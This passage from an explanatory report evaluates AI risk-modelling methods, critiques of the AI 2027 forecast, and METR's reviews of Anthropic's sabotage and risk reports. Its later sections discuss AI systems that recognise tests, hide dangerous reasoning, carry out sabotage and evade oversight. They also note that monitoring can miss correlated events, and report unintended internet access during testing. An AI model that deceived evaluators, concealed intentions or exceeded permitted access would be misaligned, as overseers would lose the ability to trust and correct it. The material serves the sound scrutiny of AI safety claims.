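| Sensitivity | Good: the simulation gives a range, and the modellers measure how much each input contributes | Good: users can change any variable and see the effect on the rest | Weak: a band can stay the same when an input doubles |
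| Structure | Fair: the models allow alternative routes, but leave out defenders' reactions and some links between inputs | Good: it can include defences and shared causes, though not feedback loops without extensions | Fair: assessors trace routes in both directions, but the formula reduces each to three probabilities |
| Limitations | Good: the modellers list many, including rare, very costly attacks that the estimates probably understate | Fair: the known weaknesses are clear, but not how far they could shift a result | Fair: wide bands admit uncertainty but don't show which way an error probably goes |
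| Validation | Weak: the checks compare experts with one another, not with actual damage | Weak: the phishing case is an illustration, not a test | Weak: other people can check the reasoning, but few events could contradict so wide a band |

The validation grades need some qualification. The scenario modellers did run one test. They gave an expert reviewer 12 probabilities, three of them secretly falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that expert review catches mistakes, but it comes from only one reviewer. Registering predictions before uplift trials, as the modellers plan to do, would be a much better test.

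The scenario method has the most "good" grades partly because its modellers have published detailed results that others can examine. A Bayesian network with nine worked cases might earn equally good grades. The scenario models are themselves simple Bayesian networks, so the real difference is whether the modeller starts from a particular attack or from a limit.

### Setting a threshold or choosing a safeguard

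In 2026, 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance held a workshop on what AI risk modelling still lacks. Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop report is the source of many points in earlier sections, compared the scenario method with the Bayesian network and didn't choose a winner. They include people who worked on each of the three AI methods, so they know the methods well but aren't neutral judges.

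They concluded that nobody can judge a model's quality without knowing what it is for. A model may be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Using one model to answer very different questions can also distort the answers.

Suppose a scenario model puts the added damage from one kind of ransomware attack at $40 million a year, and a regulator's limit for all AI-assisted cyberattacks is $500 million. To compare the two figures, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes working out how the scenario relates to the wider category it represents. The result depends on what percentage of the added damage comes from this kind of attack, which nobody has measured. At 10%, the total is $400 million and the system passes, but at 5% the total is $800 million and the system fails.

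That percentage matters much less to a developer choosing between two safeguards of equal cost. If blocking malware would prevent half of the $40 million and blocking fraudulent emails would prevent a quarter, blocking malware is the better choice at either percentage, unless fraudulent emails matter much more in the attacks the model leaves out.

| | Setting a threshold | Choosing a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
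| Question | Could the total risk be above the limit? | Which option reduces the risk more? |
| Suitable inputs | Cautious, towards the high end | Realistic |
| Tests that count most | Scope, limitations and validation | Structure and sensitivity |
| Effect of missing routes | A dangerous system may pass | Often none, if the options affect only the routes in the model |
| Best method to start with | A list of hazards, then a Bayesian network with cautious inputs | Attack scenarios |

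When a risk model is used to judge a system against a threshold, the list of hazards comes first, because a model that leaves out hazards gives only a lower bound on the risk, which can't show that the system is safe. The network then gives the probability of crossing the threshold and updates it as test results come in. If a developer has to commit to a threshold in advance, the model should also be simple enough for someone else to reproduce.

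The scenario method is better for choosing safeguards because it follows an attack step by step and shows where the attacker depends on AI. A network built to check a threshold might not have the variables needed to compare safeguards. The phishing network could show that new filters would bring the system back under its limit, but it has no variable for staff training, so it can't show whether training would work better. Its cautious inputs could also make the wrong safeguard look best, as happened to the insurer that overestimated its email losses.

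### Who sets the weights

Even for a single purpose, somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts. The choice of criteria partly determines this weighting. If every criterion on Tonn and Stiefel's list counted equally, the reception of the results would make up a third of the score and accuracy only a ninth.

Beard and colleagues defined accessibility by what small research groups can manage. A government with a large budget could reasonably ignore accessibility, and adapting a large existing model would then rank first or joint first on the other three criteria. But climate scientists and epidemiologists spent decades building their models, and nobody has an equivalent for AI. The government would have to choose the next best method or pay for a new model.

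People who build risk models have a stake in how the criteria are weighted. A company that has spent a year on detailed attack scenarios will want structure to count for more than scope. The workshop participants didn't settle who should judge models, but some thought developers should produce at least the basic models and outside evaluators should be free to challenge them. They also thought an organisation shouldn't audit a developer that pays it for other services.

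The same reasoning suggests that developers shouldn't set the weights for a threshold. A regulator or legislature should, because it has to answer to the public for the risk it allows. It should also publish the weights before anyone runs the models, so nobody can adjust them to get a preferred result. The case for outside control is weaker for safeguards. A hospital's security staff, for example, know which details of an attack affect their choices and have little reason to fool themselves.

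Some participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws together many independently built models. But they noted that governments have pressured the panel, and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. An equivalent for AI would face pressure from companies as well. Including more people in the decision would make it more legitimate, but also make agreement harder and give interested parties more chances to interfere.

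A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by setting minimum standards instead of weights. A model with a badly defined scope would then fail, whereas under weights an excellent sensitivity analysis could make up for it. The developer would also know in advance what to fix. Someone still has to choose the standards, but people may agree more easily that a threshold model must state its scope than that scope should count for 30% of the score.

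## Outside reviews of published AI forecasts and risk reports

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and government policy determines whether it then kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The group also published the forecasting model behind the story, including its code, and in June an outsider criticized the model in detail.

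Many accounts of risk use forecasts like this because the date powerful AI arrives determines how long people have to prepare for it.

### How the AI 2027 timelines model worked

The model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods. The simpler one extended a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. In early 2025 the best systems had a horizon of about 15 minutes.

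Each forecaster chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, while Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. They expected the first doubling of the horizon to take 4.5 months, and thought it roughly equally likely that every later doubling would take the same time or that each would take 10% less time than the one before. They then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up AI research, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation.

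The other method, which the forecasters preferred, began with a forecast of when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real research.

None of the authors thought 2027 was the median year for superintelligence. They thought it was plausible.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, objected most strongly to the pattern in which each doubling takes 10% less time. Under that pattern, n doublings take

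4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore predicts that in under four years AI will be able to do tasks of infinite length, whatever the starting horizon. The table shows how long each pattern takes to reach Lifland's 10 years (20,000 working hours), without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
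|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be useless, but under the second pattern it would be only eight months behind. When a Reddit user made this change in the full simulation, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

An infinite horizon could make sense, because an AI that could do anything people can do might be able to complete tasks of any length. titotal allowed that the formula might be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for choosing it over the many other curves that grow faster than exponentially. The authors gave mostly conceptual reasons. For example, they thought that going from week-long to year-long tasks takes fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this for language models,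 because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects.

Developers had begun releasing AI systems sooner after finishing them, which the authors took as a further sign of acceleration. This trend actually weakened their case, because it makes progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it was. Suppose a developer finishes one system in January 2023 and releases it seven months later, then finishes the next in January 2025 and releases it after one month. The developer released the systems 18 months apart but finished them 24 months apart. The authors agreed to remove the argument.

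titotal also found that the simulation left out important uncertainties. Every run started at exactly 15 minutes, although METR had published error bars, and every accelerating run used exactly 10%. The 10% matters far more. At 5%, reaching Lifland's threshold takes 51 months instead of 37, and at 15% it takes 28. A simulation can't show how much an input matters if the modeller never varies it.

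Parts of the write-up were misleading about what the code did. The case labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially once the model allowed for AI speeding up research. The write-up presented an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used a date that the forecasters had set by their own judgement. A graph the group shared on social media also didn't represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in 2027.

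### The reply and the later models

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo conceded several of these errors and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They kept their core conclusion that superhuman coders were a serious possibility by the end of 2027. Lifland had already updated the model. Its medians were now 2029 and 2030, but the estimated chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was still about 25% to 40%. He said that someone who rejected the accelerating curve but accepted everything else would still get a chance of more than 10%.

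They also defended the model as the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let critics see where the estimates came from and gave other forecasters something to improve on. One commenter replied that a technical analysis should be judged by an absolute standard, not against the alternatives. The commenter argued that a forecaster who chooses both the function and its parameters by intuition might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland answered that the modelling had changed his own forecast and Kokotajlo's. But he admitted that the write-up had no prominent warning about how much the model relied on intuitive choices, and that he hesitated to add one in case readers concluded the model was useless.

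The "least bad" defence is a good reason to publish a model, but it gives readers little reason to believe the model's dates, because a forecast can be better than all its rivals and still be too unreliable to plan around. The model was useful for locating disagreements. For example, a reader who doubted that doublings would speed up could remove that assumption and see how much the model's probability for 2027 fell.

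In December 2025 the group replaced the model with a much more detailed one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model and offers an alternative with eight. According to the note, changing one of the 33, which governs whether doublings get easier, could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. This is essentially the same input that titotal had found was fixed at 10% in the earlier model.

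AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. These dates aren't directly comparable with forecasts for a superhuman coder, which is a different milestone.

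As of December 2026, the original forecast is unresolved, because the scenario's superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027. Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code in its products but had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 would become about 35, ending in early 2028. This rough estimate suggests that the scenario's date was about a year too early.

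### METR's review of the first sabotage report

A developer's risk report is harder to check than *AI 2027* because much of the evidence is confidential. Anthropic (2025) tried a partial solution with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means misaligned actions by the AI itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but gave METR the full text.

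Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible. It considered nine routes, such as undermining safety research or tampering with the training data of future systems. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the conclusion but listed three significant problems with the argument.

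Two of METR's objections concerned the word "complex" in Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 had limited ability to carry out complex deception through hidden reasoning. Anthropic relied on Opus 4's good behaviour in tests, which is weak evidence if an AI can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic thought the claim largely dealt with this worry. METR replied that recognising a test might be simple, and that an AI could learn to do it in training without ever writing the thought down, so a limit on complex deception wouldn't rule it out. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, given experience with earlier systems and Opus 4's limited abilities.

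The third problem was that Anthropic had judged some routes too complex for Opus 4 without explaining how it knew. How hard it is to sabotage safety research depends on a company's precautions. METR thought existing systems might be able to do it if there were none.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its review would depend on. Several were about whether training had put pressure on the AI's written reasoning. If training penalises an AI for writing down bad intentions, the AI may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning poor evidence of what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

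An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, and much of the reduction came from Anthropic's revisions. Readers who see only the final documents will therefore underestimate how much the review achieved.

### Sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic published two reports that relied on the same survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none believed it could. It used this result as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 was too weak to automate AI research, and also as evidence that the model's ability to carry out sabotage was limited.

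METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that five of the 16 had originally disagreed. Three had said such a replacement was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers biases the count even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of the 16 misread the question, with two answering too high and two too low. The follow-up would correct only the two who answered too high.

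METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes more problems with the employee survey, which METR found after Anthropic shared the questions. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as 16 people who thought it was zero. Anthropic also told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and introduced the crucial question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could judge such abilities well even with better questions, because software developers in its own trials had misjudged how much AI affected their work.

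The argument had other problems that a better survey wouldn't have fixed. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, but didn't argue that AI research would be automated first. It also considered only full automation. METR replied that if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously and bring many of the same dangers as full automation.

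METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of use without any credible report of the system automating a dangerous field. This record of use is reasonable evidence about the risk, but it exists only because Anthropic had already released the system, so nobody could have used it to decide whether a release was safe. There will never be such a record for a system that a company keeps for internal use.

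### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report covered the systems it had on 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. The report set out a more formal risk model. For each kind of misalignment, the model multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic supported these terms with verbal grades, not measured probabilities.

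Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because recent incidents had made the company less certain. This is an informal version of the adjustment that Ord and colleagues recommend for the chance that an argument is flawed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with the "low" rating in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) but disputed much of the reasoning. Several of Anthropic's other claims depend on the claim that its systems are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" for evading oversight. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from tests that an AI with such capabilities might recognise.

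Anthropic also argued that a misaligned AI would have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being detected, the chance of catching at least one in 50 is 99.5%. But Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's systems had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, and the company noticed only when it later searched its records. If each occasion independently had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting someone, the chance of missing all of them would have been less than one in a million. The failures clearly weren't independent, and monitoring can miss every instance of a type of event it isn't set up to detect.

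Anthropic now listed eight routes to catastrophe and claimed that they covered the risk well enough. Mowshowitz objected that the company had planned specifically for those eight, so its success with them is little evidence that it could handle dangers it hadn't considered. He also thought the focus on deliberate harm was too narrow, because an AI pursuing some other goal can do great damage as a side effect.

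METR examined the section on automated research again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July systems was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come before the danger is great. The disagreement still matters, because a threshold is supposed to commit a developer to act at a point chosen in advance, even if the developer still thinks the risk is low.

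Changing a threshold can also change a risk report's conclusion. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people making them. The new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its systems might provide significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. The narrower definition may be better, but a reader comparing the two reports needs to know that the threshold changed.

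### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a risk model. Developers who sign it commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling the risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", and estimating its probability and severity in numbers or words. They also have to let independent evaluators test their systems unless, for example, they can't find anyone qualified. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" only broadly, as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, and doesn't specify which modelling methods qualify. The Code also doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough or how accurate an estimate has to be.

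California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers have to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. When they release a new system, they have to summarise their assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They also have to submit to the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. They can withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but have to describe what kind of material they withheld and why.

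SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, and its threshold for casualties and damage applies to a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable an incident has to be before the risk is material. It also leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents, however large the total. Developers don't have to estimate a probability or use any particular method, so the law doesn't clearly rule out a survey whose lowest answer is "under 50%".

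### Independence, access and secrecy

Since the law leaves so much open, the quality of a risk report depends heavily on who reviews it and what they can see. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's reports had quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe theirs as relatively lightweight. (Jurkovic is the same forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* model.)

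| METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Full report, an internal review, answers to follow-up questions, one structured interview with an employee | Review under a nondisclosure agreement; Anthropic made no changes |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto; METR made one minor point less revealing |
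| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, an internal review, some results of internal monitoring | Redaction and veto; Anthropic redacted nothing |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else | Redaction and veto; Anthropic redacted nothing |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |

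A developer's veto over publication weakens a favourable review even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't tell whether an unfavourable review would have been published. METR had some protection against this in its two reviews from the spring of 2026. Anthropic let it say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people could have asked why if either had never appeared.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they are close to, would probably disqualify METR. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports similar attacks on evaluators with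 close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. The two complaints suggest opposite biases, since friends at a company might make a reviewer too lenient, while a prior belief in catastrophe might make one too harsh.

METR's published criticisms are evidence against the charge of leniency. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But it has accepted the main conclusion in all four of the reviews whose verdicts appear above, from October 2025 to November 2026 (leaving aside the lightweight October review). Readers would see the same result whether the risk really was low or METR was unwilling to reject the conclusion. It would help if METR stated in advance what evidence would make it reject one. Developers could also plant a few errors in a report, as the cyberattack modellers did with their reviewer,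 to see how many METR catches.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The company's chief executive had compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't send its supervisor away.

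SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has more direct rules on funding and access. It discloses whether a company funded each assessment, refuses funding that depends on the results, and says in its public report when it didn't have enough access to judge something.

Even an independent reviewer needs something definite to check. Huo (2026) describes doubts about both the science and the independence of AI safety evaluations in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. An accountant can check a company's profits against agreed rules, but there are no agreed rules for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, so a reviewer has to rely on judgement that outsiders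 can't inspect.

Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public where possible, but some of it can't be, because it would help people misuse AI or show competitors how a company trains its systems. In its first reviews, METR checked whether each redaction was justified and whether the missing text affected any of its disagreements with the report. For the pilot, METR found the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor. The final public version disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, but not the estimate itself. METR thought that redaction was appropriate, although it hadn't been able to verify the estimate directly.

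For the August report, Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to look for omissions, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The AI took 24 minutes and first disclosed its conflict of interest. It found the misalignment section largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could safely have given a less detailed account. Anthropic published the criticism. An AI can't independently review the company that trained it, but it can search far more internal material than METR's staff can, and a person can then check what it finds.

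A reviewer can also assess the risk from scratch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does this for AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is better for finding routes to harm that the developer missed, because a reviewer who goes through a developer's claims one by one will tend to accept the developer's list of what could go wrong.

### What outsiders found that the authors had missed

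| Fault | How outsiders found it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve hardly depended on its starting point | They worked out the formula and reran the code with an absurd value | The authors defended the curve but began varying its rate |
| An argument for faster progress pointed the other way | titotal replotted the data by the date when developers finished each system | The authors agreed to remove it |
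| Training may have affected Opus 4's written reasoning | METR asked for more detail about Anthropic's first answer | Anthropic revised parts of its report |
| One of the 16 employees never directly answered the main question | METR asked about the follow-up conversations | METR expected Anthropic to correct the count |
| The Opus 4.6 report didn't state that it assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale | METR compared it with the pilot report, which did | METR still had the objection after Anthropic's March revision |

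The outside reviewers found most of these faults by checking the code, the survey or the facts supporting an answer, not just the published argument. Hundreds of people reviewed the text of *AI 2027* before publication, according to its authors, although some read only parts of it. One person who read the code found problems that all of them had apparently missed.

Outsiders also missed what may have been the most serious fault in Anthropic's February report. For about 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons weren't running on the platforms where some 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its systems. The report hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" and warned that other gaps like this were now more likely.

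METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, the text would have given it no reason to ask about the contractors. To know to ask about them, METR would have needed to compare the places the report covered with a complete list of the places where people could use Anthropic's systems.
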